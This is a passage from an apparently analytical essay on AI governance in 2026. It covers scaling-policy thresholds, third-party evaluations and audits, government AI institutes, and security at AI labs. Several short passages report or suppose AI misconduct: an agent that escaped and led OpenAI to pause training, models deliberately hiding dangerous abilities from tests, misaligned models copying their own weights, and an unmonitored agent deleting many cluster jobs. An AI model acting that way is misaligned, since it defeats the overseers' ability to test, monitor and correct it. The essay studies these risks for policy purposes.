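| May 2026 | New chemical and biological weapons | Redefines the threshold to match the threat more closely |
| July 2026 | Automated AI research | Does not count AI help that only offsets a slowdown from other causes |

Some of Anthropic's reasons for these changes are good. For example, it argued that jailbreaks were a more likely route to biological misuse than theft by an insider. But the company loosened that security standard in the same month it first had to meet it, and outsiders can't easily tell whether it did so because the standard was wrong or because the change was convenient.

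Whether a model had crossed the threshold for automated AI research became an open question in the autumn of 2026. A model can cross it by making AI progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, provided that further acceleration also looks likely. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version, giving a central estimate just below two but calling a higher true figure plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators.

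In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Cotra thinks Anthropic has crossed it. In November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Days later, it decided that Mythos 5.2 had not met it, but Mowshowitz disputes this.

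The measurements are consistent with Anthropic's view. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR's estimate of the acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if METR includes other companies' models. But the difference between 1.97 and 2 can hardly matter for safety, so a company that applies the threshold strictly could delay precautions for no good reason.

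Crossing the threshold would also have fewer consequences than it once did. Anthropic's earlier policy implied that the company would pause if it could not keep risks acceptable. Since February 2026, it has promised to delay highly capable models only when it has a clear lead or when all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures that it has yet to match. It may still pause in other cases, but it has not promised to do so in a close race against careless rivals, which is probably the most dangerous situation.

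Anthropic argues that pausing alone would let less careful companies set the pace. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders believe Anthropic broke its commitments. Williams and Freund point out that the old policy already had an escape clause, and that the threat of a costly pause gave Anthropic a reason not to admit crossing a threshold. Lighter consequences make it easier to report a result honestly, but the result then has less effect on what the company does.

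### Releases that tests changed

Tests have also led to more cautious releases. OpenAI, for example, placed early limits on Astra's hacking abilities. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it redirected requests on some dangerous topics to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says these safeguards were deliberately conservative and affected less than 5% of sessions on average. Only a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers received Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards removed.

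Anthropic later loosened some of these restrictions. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company cut the number of blocked biology requests by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still barring work in areas such as virology and toxicology. If most of the blocked requests were harmless, this change reduced safety only slightly.

Safeguards can also make a wider release possible. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) says that safeguards against misuse allow the company to offer Fable to everyone. The tests and safeguards lowered the risk if Anthropic would have released the model anyway. But if it would otherwise have limited the model to a few trusted users, they made a riskier release acceptable, and the risk depends largely on how well the safeguards work. For most models, commercial pressure makes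 it more likely that the company would have released the model anyway.

### When alarming results change nothing

Evaluators usually report results without recommending whether a company should release the model. Anton Leicht argues in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that this gradually makes inaction normal. People see an alarming result, then a release, then no disaster. Opponents of regulation can later use this history to dismiss a more serious warning.

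Leicht argues that if evaluation results show today's models are seriously dangerous, evaluators should be urging companies to stop. Leicht thinks it more likely that the results only show where AI is heading, in which case presenting them as alarming news wastes credibility. More testing could then make matters worse, even if each test is sound.

Leicht also thinks that incentives favour less useful tests. A headline that a model can deceive people is almost as striking whether the model does so in 1% of trials or 50%, so evaluators gain little attention by measuring how often models misbehave in realistic use. Companies may even welcome frightening results as advertising. Readers who were already worried notice that the model misbehaved, while sceptics reading the same result notice that researchers had prompted it to.

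Events in 2026 partly support this argument. Anthropic admits that its thresholds did not produce the agreement about risk it had hoped for. In August it raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", but Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company was not slowing development broadly. Anthropic did keep Model 2 for internal use, but it may have had many reasons for that, and a model can still do harm inside the company.

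Real incidents seem to have had more effect than test scores. Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents when it raised its estimate, and OpenAI paused training after an agent escaped. People can dismiss a score as artificial more easily than a break-in at another company. Such incidents can undo some of the normalization that Leicht describes, but only after the harm has begun.

Leicht proposes that evaluators, or a neutral body that combines their findings, give a clear recommendation for each model, from no release to unrestricted release. They would also say whether a warning concerns the current model or later ones, so that people could judge whether past warnings had been wrong. However, a company can stop inviting evaluators who recommend against its releases, unless someone else chooses the testers.

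### Making audits more than a seal of approval

On 3 December 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic set deadlines with the White House for outside checks on their work, as Reuters reported in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Each company will hire an external auditor by 31 December to monitor model safety. They also committed to having minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by then.

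The commitments are voluntary, like the September accord they put into practice (described in Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The auditors may also have little to check against at first, because the companies have an extra month to put minimum standards in place. Hiring an auditor therefore proves very little by itself.

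METR's reviews of Anthropic show that the first requirement of a serious audit is access. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal report and called their review relatively lightweight. For its later study of accelerating research, METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewed about 15 employees, although it still lacked unrestricted access to unreleased models. The deeper access let METR learn how close Anthropic's private estimate was to the threshold.

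Auditors must also be free to publish. Anthropic could have vetoed the review by Jurkovic and colleagues, though it removed nothing. According to METR, Anthropic justified its heavy redactions in the later study by saying that the details could speed up other developers. That worry is legitimate, but a second independent auditor who could see the redacted evidence would make the public less dependent on METR's word.

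If companies choose their own auditors, they can look for lenient ones. Suppose each of five auditors has an independent 20% chance of approving a dangerous model. A company that can consult all five and publish only the most favorable verdict has a 67% chance of getting approval. Anthropic's policy bars reviewers who have a financial interest in the company, and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, must approve the choice of reviewer. But the policy automatically requires an outside review only if a model crosses the threshold for automated AI research and the public report is heavily redacted. Anthropic decides whether a model crosses that threshold, and if it decides that the model doesn't, no review is required, although the Trust can still request one.

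Auditors should check the assumptions behind a test as well as its score. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), OpenAI answered an "assurance checklist" during METR's evaluation of GPT-5, and the answers made METR more confident that the results were not misleading. Barnett and Thiergart would go further, requiring developers to publish and justify each assumption and regulators to halt development if the justification is inadequate. They think many of the assumptions cannot currently be justified, so a strict version of this rule would amount to a moratorium. A milder rule could let auditors delay a release until the company had answered their questions.

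### Takeoff speed and alignment difficulty

Evaluations are most useful if takeoff is gradual, because warning signs are then more likely to appear well before dangerous abilities do. If a warning sign appears six months before the danger and a company tests its models every six months, it will always test in time. If progress is twice as fast, the gap shrinks to three months and the chance of a test within it falls to 50%. At ten times the speed, the chance is 10%. Testing after a fixed amount of progress instead of a fixed time would solve this problem, but evaluators would have to work faster and companies would still have less time to build safeguards.

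Tests are already falling behind models' abilities. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) find in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to automating AI research are becoming harder to measure. In a fast takeoff, people might no longer understand the research well enough to know what to test for. A dangerous ability could also appear at the same time as its warning sign, so even constant testing would give no advance notice. Testing before public release would be too late if the model could do serious harm during training or internal use.

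If alignment is easy, the main danger is misuse, and evaluators only have to find what attackers could find. Evaluators have an advantage because they can test models without safeguards. They lose this advantage if the weights are public, since attackers can then keep improving their methods after the test. Passing an evaluation should therefore count for less if the company plans to publish the weights.

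If alignment is very hard, a model may deliberately hide a dangerous ability during a test. Suppose a test detects the ability in 80% of the models that have it and do their best, but in only 20% of those that try to hide it. If a model had a 30% chance of being dangerous beforehand, the chance after a pass is about 8% if dangerous models do their best and 26% if they try to hide the ability. A regulator cannot tell the two passes apart. Evaluators can sometimes bring out a hidden ability with extra training, but this requires examples of the task done well, which people cannot supply for abilities beyond their own. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists hidden abilities, undetected awareness of tests and sudden changes in larger models among the limitations of its analysis.

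If powerful AI is decades away, evaluators have time to develop better tests and auditors can establish their independence, but people also have longer to get used to warnings without consequences. If it is a year or two away, companies will probably have to rely on the tests they have. On any timeline, a model's success at a dangerous task is a good reason for caution because it shows that the model can do the task. Failure at the task is a much weaker reason to proceed, especially if progress is fast or the model may be hiding what it can do.

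## Technical expertise inside government

Somebody outside the AI companies has to be able to tell a strong safety test from a weak one. The Asterisk essay makes a unanimous recommendation that governments build that ability. It suggests that officials evaluate models where national security is at stake, organise defences that AI companies can't install themselves, and watch for rapid AI progress in secret.

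A government that understands AI should make better choices than one that doesn't, however AI develops. But understanding AI also helps a government pursue its aims, some of which could make a catastrophe more likely.

### What Britain and the United States have built

The measure usually combines specialist hiring, an institute that tests models, rules for reporting incidents, and computing power for public research. Britain has gone further than most countries. Its AI Security Institute (AISI) grew out of a 2023 meeting in Downing Street, where the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind told Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, that AI was advancing at a pace that surprised even them, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

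By March 2026 the institute had more than 100 technical staff and had tested more than 30 advanced models, according to the annual report of its parent department, DSIT (2026). Its budget is about $80 million a year, and in October the government announced a further £120 million (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). Its tests of Claude Mythos in April showed that the model could exploit security weaknesses, and Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) reports that other countries wanted to learn from the work.

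The institute's staff can also reach people in power. Jade Leung, its vice-chair, has advised the government's AI Taskforce on security since September, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). On 29 November the AI Security Institute (2026) wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, whose office published the letter the next day. According to the summary in The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the institute believes that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems. Burnham wants the G20 countries to agree on a response in 2027.

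But the institute mainly advises, and it gets access to models through agreements with their developers. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a minister telling the House of Lords in June that the institute was one of only a handful of organisations that had access to Mythos and Fable before their release. By September the Financial Times was reporting that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. Because this access is voluntary, it can end just as a stronger model appears.

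The American counterpart is much smaller. For 2026, Congress gave the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) $10 million of the $55 million for AI work at its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), according to *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026). NIST has requested $28 million for the centre in 2027. Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsors a bill to establish the centre in law, thinks it needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

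The centre has also lacked stable leadership. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, describes a director whom the government hired and fired within days in April, and a successor who resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has filled in since. The centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, because President Trump prefers to call AI "super intelligence".

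According to the same story, the centre has stopped publishing its research, and its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Some of its work still comes out. Its website has an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model from mid-June, and in October the company Scale published a test of chemistry risks developed with the centre (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026).

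American companies also choose whether to take part in federal tests. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in August the White House completed a voluntary framework for testing how well models can hack. *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) adds that the government had not released the text, so outsiders couldn't judge whether the tests were any good.

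Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which DSIT introduced in November 2025, would set stricter incident-reporting requirements for essential services and their key suppliers. The rules could reveal an AI-assisted attack on a hospital, but they might not cover an accident inside an AI company. Britain also has Isambard-AI, a supercomputer that opened at the University of Bristol in July 2025. Computing power matters for testing. According to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026), the institute warned in July 2026 that cheap tests can understate a model's hacking ability and that the most informative tests may be expensive. A centre with $10 million a year can't run many expensive tests.

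### Why knowledge should help in every scenario

CFG rates government hiring as valuable in all five of its scenarios. It argues that officials without technical knowledge can't ask outside experts the right questions or choose between experts who disagree. CFG gives the example of a Dutch advisory council that spent three and a half years on a 500-page report about AI and public values. The report came out three weeks before ChatGPT and doesn't mention large language models.

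Decision theory offers a more general argument. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information can't lower the expected value of a rational person's best choice, since they can always ignore it. Suppose officials think a model has a 20% chance of being dangerous. Releasing it is worth 1 if it is safe and −10 if it is dangerous, and blocking it is worth 0. Without a test, they should block it, because releasing it has an expected value of −1.2. A perfect test would let them release it only if it is safe, which raises the expected value to 0.8. If they know the test is worthless, they still block the model and lose nothing.

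Good's proof measures value by the decision-maker's own aims, so better information helps a government whether it wants to prevent a catastrophe or beat a rival. The proof also assumes that nobody else reacts to what the decision-maker learns. Rivals do react, and in some of the race models described earlier, teams took greater risks once they knew how close their competitors were.

Britain's response to the cryptography announcement of December 2026 shows government expertise working as its supporters hope. According to The Record, the American government briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency, which then confirmed Anthropic and OpenAI's discovery and saw no immediate threat. Because the agency had its own cryptographers, it could do more than repeat what it had heard, and the public got a second opinion on the companies' claims without anyone publishing the method.

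The episode also shows how much public knowledge can depend on a few states. Britain could check the discovery because the US government chose to share it. Britain's cybersecurity agency is part of GCHQ, the intelligence service that breaks foreign codes, so the people who can warn the public about a flaw have colleagues who could exploit it. There is no public evidence that they have done so in this case.

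### Why giving a government an option isn't neutral

People who are unsure which AI policy is best often favour building government capacity now and deciding later how to use it, a rationale they call option value. In a company, the people who keep an option open usually decide how to use it. Holden Karnofsky argued in an October 2025 interview, quoted in *Quotes*, that this reasoning fails in politics because the people who create an option don't control it. They can't know who will be in office when it matters or whether those people will share their goals, so creating the option could do harm. He added that most measures that affect policy either centralise or decentralise power, and so have a high chance of being negative.

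The American centre has already changed in this way. It began under President Biden, when companies agreed to share safety information with it. In *NIST Budget Update*, Gates and Szakal (June 2026) said that the extra money would help to accelerate AI innovation, spread American AI abroad and secure "marketplace dominance over foreign competitors". A presentation by NIST (2026) lists tracking competition with China among the centre's focus areas, and the centre's NIST web page also lists guarding American technology against burdensome foreign regulation. Someone who supported the centre in 2023 in the hope of slowing a dangerous race would have helped to build an organisation that now works partly on winning that race.

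The centre still works on safety, since the same budget request covers tests for cyber, chemical and biological threats. But the change took less than three years, and few of the centre's first supporters could have predicted it.

Officials may also race because they understand the stakes. In 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. The letter accurately described what physics had made possible, and it helped start the American bomb project. An official who learns that AI could soon automate its own development might conclude that the country needs stronger safeguards, or that it must build such AI before other countries do.

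A focus on security can also displace work on safety. Security specialists ask who might steal or misuse a model, while safety researchers also ask whether the model will do what its developers intend. An executive order of June 2026 told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to build a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. The NSA's director decides when to share the results with developers and researchers. *CAISI Letter* (Budd, 2026), a Republican senator's appeal to the White House, accepts that the NSA has valuable expertise but asks the government to let CAISI keep publishing, because outside researchers build on its findings. Classified results can help the government defend its networks, but they are of little use to foreign regulators or university laboratories.

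The people with the most relevant knowledge may not be involved. Geller (2026) reports in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that the cybersecurity agency named in that order was missing from the government's latest AI security project.

Hiring experts from AI companies also brings those companies' influence into government. These recruits are useful because of their recent industry experience, but they may have friends at their old employers or hope to return. CFG therefore recommends conflict-of-interest rules and a waiting period between jobs. Company support can have a similar effect. Britain is spending £100 million on a new AI biosecurity laboratory, which will also receive up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic. Its managers might hesitate to criticise companies that provide so much of its resources.

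Parliament could watch for such problems, but it needs access too. The House of Commons Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained in September that it had waited almost two months for confirmation of its request to meet AISI.

Karnofsky's argument shows that the effect of new capacity is uncertain, not that it is harmful. Governments will make decisions about AI whether or not they employ people who understand it, so a critic of expertise has to argue that ignorant officials would do less damage than informed ones. This is most plausible if the officials' aims are bad and their ignorance keeps them from acting.

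### Loss of control and power concentration

Measures that help control AI systems often also help a few people control everyone else. Helen Toner argued in November 2025, for example, that having only a few leading companies makes coordination and regulation easier, but that if the world avoids a catastrophe that way, a very small group will hold an extremely powerful technology.

In the same conversation, Rob Wiblin said that many obvious solutions to either problem make the other one worse. The policies a person favours therefore depend heavily on how likely they think each danger is. Someone at the top of Wiblin's range for the probability of a catastrophic loss of control (0.1% to 50%) might reluctantly accept more concentrated power, while someone at the bottom would think that doing so created more risk than it removed.

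To see how strongly the estimate matters, suppose a measure reduces the risk of losing control by a tenth but adds 0.5 percentage points of risk from power concentration. All the numbers in this example are invented except Wiblin's range.

A measure might remove a tenth of the risk of losing control but add 0.5 percentage points of risk from power concentration. If the risk of losing control is 50%, the measure removes 5 points and adds 0.5, so total risk falls by 4.5 points. If the risk of losing control is 0.1%, the measure removes only 0.01 points, so total risk rises by 0.49 points. The measure breaks even when the risk of losing control is 5%, because a tenth of that is 0.5 points. In general, a measure that removes a fraction f of the risk of losing control and adds a points of risk from power concentration breaks even when the risk of losing control is a/f.

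Wiblin's range extends well above and below 5%, so informed people could agree on all of the measure's effects and still disagree about whether it does more good than harm. The calculation treats the two catastrophes as equally bad and assumes that they don't overlap. If a power grab is half as bad as losing control, the break-even point falls to 2.5%.

### Whether the risk comes from expertise or authority

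CFG wants governments to have both the expertise to find out what AI systems can do and what might go wrong, and the authority to make others act on those findings. Its reason is that experts who can only advise may see a danger and be unable to stop it. But expertise and authority have different side effects, and a government can have a lot of one and little of the other.

In the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, authority mattered far more than technical knowledge. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military wouldn't use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

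Courts have disagreed about whether this was lawful. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, describes two rulings under different laws. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In October the company asked the full court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November.

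Someone worried about power concentration will see this as a warning, because the government penalised a company that had tried to limit surveillance and needed no new AI agency to do so. Someone more worried about the power of AI companies could answer that an elected government shouldn't let a supplier decide how it defends the country. On either view, the case weakens the argument that keeping officials ignorant makes them harmless. Better technical advice might have helped the judges assess how much influence a developer has over a model already in use, but it couldn't have settled how much surveillance a government should be allowed to carry out.

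Three proposals in Congress would combine expertise with new authority. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) explains that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None is law yet. They differ in how far they go:

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
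- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

Stronger rules have support in both parties. CyberScoop's *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (2026) reports that in October the Democratic senator Maria Cantwell and the Republican senator Mike Rounds urged the administration to mandate safety standards and independent testing.

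All three proposals would address a weakness of the British institute, because a company could no longer stop the government from acting by refusing to cooperate. They would also give officials more bargaining power over companies. A regulator that can only block a model has to decide to do so and defend the decision, whereas under an approval system officials can hold a model back by doing nothing. That is safer if the model is dangerous, but easier to abuse if officials want something else from the company. The regulator would also be in the same department as the existing centre, whose staff the White House has already drawn closer to itself. However, none of the proposals would override stronger state laws, so a weak or captured federal regulator couldn't lower the standard everywhere.

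The earlier example can be extended to compare these arrangements. The effects are again invented. A minus sign means that total risk falls.

| Arrangement | Cut in loss-of-control risk | Added power-concentration risk | Change if loss-of-control risk is 0.1% | If it is 10% | If it is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institute that tests, publishes and advises | 2% | 0.02 points | +0.018 | −0.18 | −0.98 |
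| Same institute with power to block releases, under court review | 10% | 0.5 points | +0.49 | −0.5 | −4.5 |
| Same power, with secret results and no court review | 10% | 2 points | +1.99 | +1 | −3 |

On these numbers, most of the danger comes from authority, especially authority that nobody can check. The advisory institute breaks even when the risk of losing control is 1%, the institute with a reviewed power to block at 5%, and the one with an unchecked power at 20%. But authority also provides most of the benefit, so the institute with the reviewed power is a better choice than the advisory one for anyone who puts the risk of losing control above 6%.

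Expertise still carries some risk, because it can encourage a race and because a respected institute makes it easier to argue for new powers later. That risk is smaller when the knowledge isn't confined to the executive. A parliament or court with its own technical staff could challenge a minister's claim that secrecy or an emergency power was necessary. Publishing test methods also helps, because other governments can repeat the tests and notice if a government is hiding something.

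### How the scenario changes the balance

On a short timeline, the experts already in government matter most. CFG notes that recruits from industry can wait 6 to 18 months for a security clearance, and most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start. If powerful AI is a year away, most of those measures would start too late, and some of the recruits would still be waiting for clearance. Leung told The Star that she worries about how fast the technology moves compared with the governments that have to respond. A short timeline makes Karnofsky's problem smaller, since people can reasonably guess who will be in office next year. Over twenty years, several governments with different aims will inherit whatever powers today's legislators create, though legislators and courts will also have more time to correct mistakes.

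A fast takeoff makes government authority more valuable and more dangerous. If capabilities grow substantially within weeks, a regulator that needs months to act can't prevent much. But if officials can act within days, their orders will take effect long before a court reviews them. A month after Anthropic asked for a rehearing, the ruling against it still stood, and in a fast takeoff a month could be decisive. Legislators could partly address this by making emergency orders expire after a few weeks unless a court or the legislature renewed them.

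The difficulty of alignment affects which of the two catastrophes is more likely. If alignment is easy, AI systems will reliably obey whoever controls them, and a government with unchecked authority over them could do without many of the soldiers and officials who might refuse an unlawful order. Expertise would still help the government regulate companies, but new powers over the systems themselves would need strict limits. If alignment is very hard, the power to halt development could prevent a catastrophe, but a government that seized a misaligned system wouldn't really control it. Officials would need enough expertise to recognise that before trying to seize one.

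## Information security at AI companies

Criminals, rival companies and foreign spies could copy a powerful AI system without its owner noticing. Information security makes this harder, and it is one of the least opposed AI safety measures. But the strongest defences also make it harder for outsiders to see what a company is doing, and they protect the company's lead regardless of how it plans to use that lead.

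### What companies protect, and from whom

Model weights are the most obvious target. A thief who copies them and has enough chips can run the model without the developer's safeguards or monitoring.

Companies also protect algorithmic insights, the methods that let them train better models with less computing power. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a thief who learned a year's worth of new methods could train an equally good model with roughly a third of the computing power.

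The training systems need protection too. An attacker who got into them could spoil a model or give it hidden behaviour without taking anything.

The usual scale for judging these defences comes from the RAND Corporation. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024) describes 38 ways to attack weights, estimates which kinds of attackers could carry out each one, and defines five security levels. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, also at RAND, extended the scale to algorithmic insights.

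| Level | Attackers it should stop | What it takes to protect insights at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Basic security |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Good business practice, with access only for those who need it |
| 3 | Cybercrime gangs and ordinary insiders | Formal secrecy ratings, separate networks, checks on staff and suppliers |
| 4 | Routine operations by the most capable states | Isolated facilities, government-style vetting, limits on travel and communication |
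| 5 | Those states' top-priority operations | Stricter versions of the same measures, probably with government help |

Insights are harder to protect than weights because an employee can reveal one in a short conversation. The experts RAND consulted thought that even weak attackers could exploit careless staff. Weights take longer to steal because they are large. If a company limits outgoing data to one megabyte a second, a thief needs more than 11 days to copy a terabyte, which gives the company time to notice.

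### The state of security in 2026

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported on security reviews that put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3. Anthropic disputed the reviews because RAND did them without access to its internal systems (Faisal 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*).

In *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company said that its protections were not meant to stop sophisticated insiders or state hackers using previously unknown flaws, and that no leading developer could stop them. The report lists ten controls the company uses, including limits on outgoing data and a rule that two people must approve access to weights. Anthropic redacted its caveats on six of the ten without saying which six.

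Attackers may not need a model's weights to misuse it. In April 2026, Anthropic learned that contractors at its data-labelling suppliers had exploited a flaw to use models outside their assigned work, though nobody took any weights. The models included Mythos Preview, then among Anthropic's most capable, which was accessible for roughly two weeks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

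Rivals can also use distillation, training a model on another model's answers. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that American agencies accused six Chinese companies of doing this on a large scale with Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. Anthropic now rewrites some of the reasoning its models show, so that models trained on it learn less. In its tests, this made the transcripts less useful for teaching coding and hacking, but the results for biology were mixed. Anthropic also expects blocking distillation and other legitimate routes to make stealing the weights more attractive.

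Better security would be expensive. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied OpenAI and Anthropic, told the Financial Times that they would have to isolate systems from outside networks, control their suppliers more tightly and restrict what employees can see. Mehta (2026) notes in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* that these steps could slow the development of new models.

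### Why security looks robust

The simplest argument for better security is that fewer dangerous people will have dangerous models. This holds on any timeline and however hard alignment turns out to be, because criminals can misuse even a perfectly obedient model, and a misaligned model is no safer after it is stolen.

Security also helps a company control its own AI. The barriers that stop a spy from copying weights can stop a misaligned model from copying itself, and the company can use the same records to find out what either one did. Anthropic's risk report describes an AI agent that deleted a large number of jobs on a sensitive computing cluster. Anthropic believes this was a mistake but can't confirm it, because its monitoring didn't cover the agent.

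Third, security preserves a lead, which a cautious company could use for safety work. Suppose a company is L months ahead and has a probability t of suffering a theft that wipes out its lead. If strong security rules out theft but slows the company by c months, the company keeps a lead of L − c months. Without the security, its expected lead is (1 − t)L. Security therefore gives the company a larger expected lead if t is greater than c/L.

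If strict controls slow a company by 20% for a year, they set it back 2.4 months. For a company that is 12 months ahead, the controls save more of the lead than they lose, on average, if the chance of theft without them is above 20%. For a company that is three months ahead, the chance has to be above 80%. A theft might not wipe out the whole lead, because stolen weights don't include the skills needed to build the next model. If it wiped out only half, the first threshold would rise to 40%, and the company with the three-month lead would lose more from the controls than from the theft itself.

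Security can therefore benefit the world and still hurt a company in a close race. A rule that applied to every domestic competitor would remove much of this problem, since all of them would slow down together, but foreign competitors outside the rule would still gain ground. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that AI companies should be required to do much more.

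Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) illustrates the incentive. It recommends roughly level 4 security for the whole industry once models can automate AI research, but doesn't commit Anthropic to meeting that standard if other companies don't. AI Lab Watch, a project that tracks companies' safety plans, found that Google DeepMind also recommended level 4 only once AI research is done largely without people. Anyone who stole a model at that point could use it to automate their own AI research.

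Good security makes agreements to slow down AI development more effective. Without it, a thief could copy the leading companies' best model during a pause, continue from where they stopped, and take the lead. An agreement can also make security easier, since Anthropic's policy says that companies under a credible shared safety regime needn't treat one another as threats to their model weights.

### Who benefits from a secure lead

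Protection against theft probably reduces the risk of accidents even when the leading AI company is careless. Security strengthens that company by protecting its lead, but theft doesn't make it more careful. Theft gives the company a reason to hurry, and the thief may remove any existing safeguards.

The case for security is weaker when the leader might use AI to dominate others. Rivals with a stolen copy might be able to resist, so perfect security could increase the risk of power concentration. Suppose a secure lead lowers the risk of catastrophe by 10 percentage points if the leader can be trusted with power and raises it by 5 if not. Security then lowers risk on average only if the leader has more than a one-in-three chance of being trustworthy. Even below that threshold, theft would be a poor remedy, because the model would go to whoever was best at stealing it rather than to a court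 or legislature.

The leader may also be a government. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes a voluntary arrangement that lets the US government preview a model before anyone else, and treats an export control directive as a more direct sign of the government's control over AI companies. A company that keeps foreign spies out may still have to share its model with its own government, so tight security can strengthen one state relative to others.

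Security can also limit the leader's power if it applies to the people at the top. Anthropic's policy recommends that, once AI can automate research, companies use internal barriers and monitoring to stop even the chief executive from getting around the rules on how staff may use a model. A founder who wanted a model to help seize power would then need several other people to cooperate. This is one of the few security measures that lowers both the risk from theft and the risk from the owner, though again it is a recommendation for the industry and not a promise.

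### Preventing theft without hiding progress

The Asterisk essay, whose writers all warn against capabilities rising rapidly in secret, lists what companies should quickly tell the public: capability trends, the rules they try to instil in their models, their methods for aligning and controlling those models, safety incidents, and relevant test results. Almost none of this information would help anyone copy a model's weights.

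The two kinds of secrecy can also be separated in practice. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a company could hold its weights at level 4 while keeping its insights at level 2. A company can guard its weights closely and still publish much of its research, but it can't protect its insights without also protecting its weights, because a stolen model can reveal how its developers made it.

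Anthropic's August report is some evidence that a company can work on security and still be open. According to Axios, it disclosed that staff used the unreleased Model 2 "heavily" for coding and other work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, was grateful that the company had revealed a lot of new information, some of it alarming, without being obliged to. But the public depends on the company's willingness to disclose such things. A developer with equally good security and less candour could run a much stronger model internally for months with little chance of outsiders noticing.

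Some information has to stay secret. Anthropic removed descriptions of specific weaknesses in its monitoring from the public version of the report, partly to keep them out of the data that future models learn from. This is reasonable, since attackers and misaligned models could exploit those weaknesses. As with withheld test results, an independent reviewer could check the full version, but only if the reviewer's own security is good enough.

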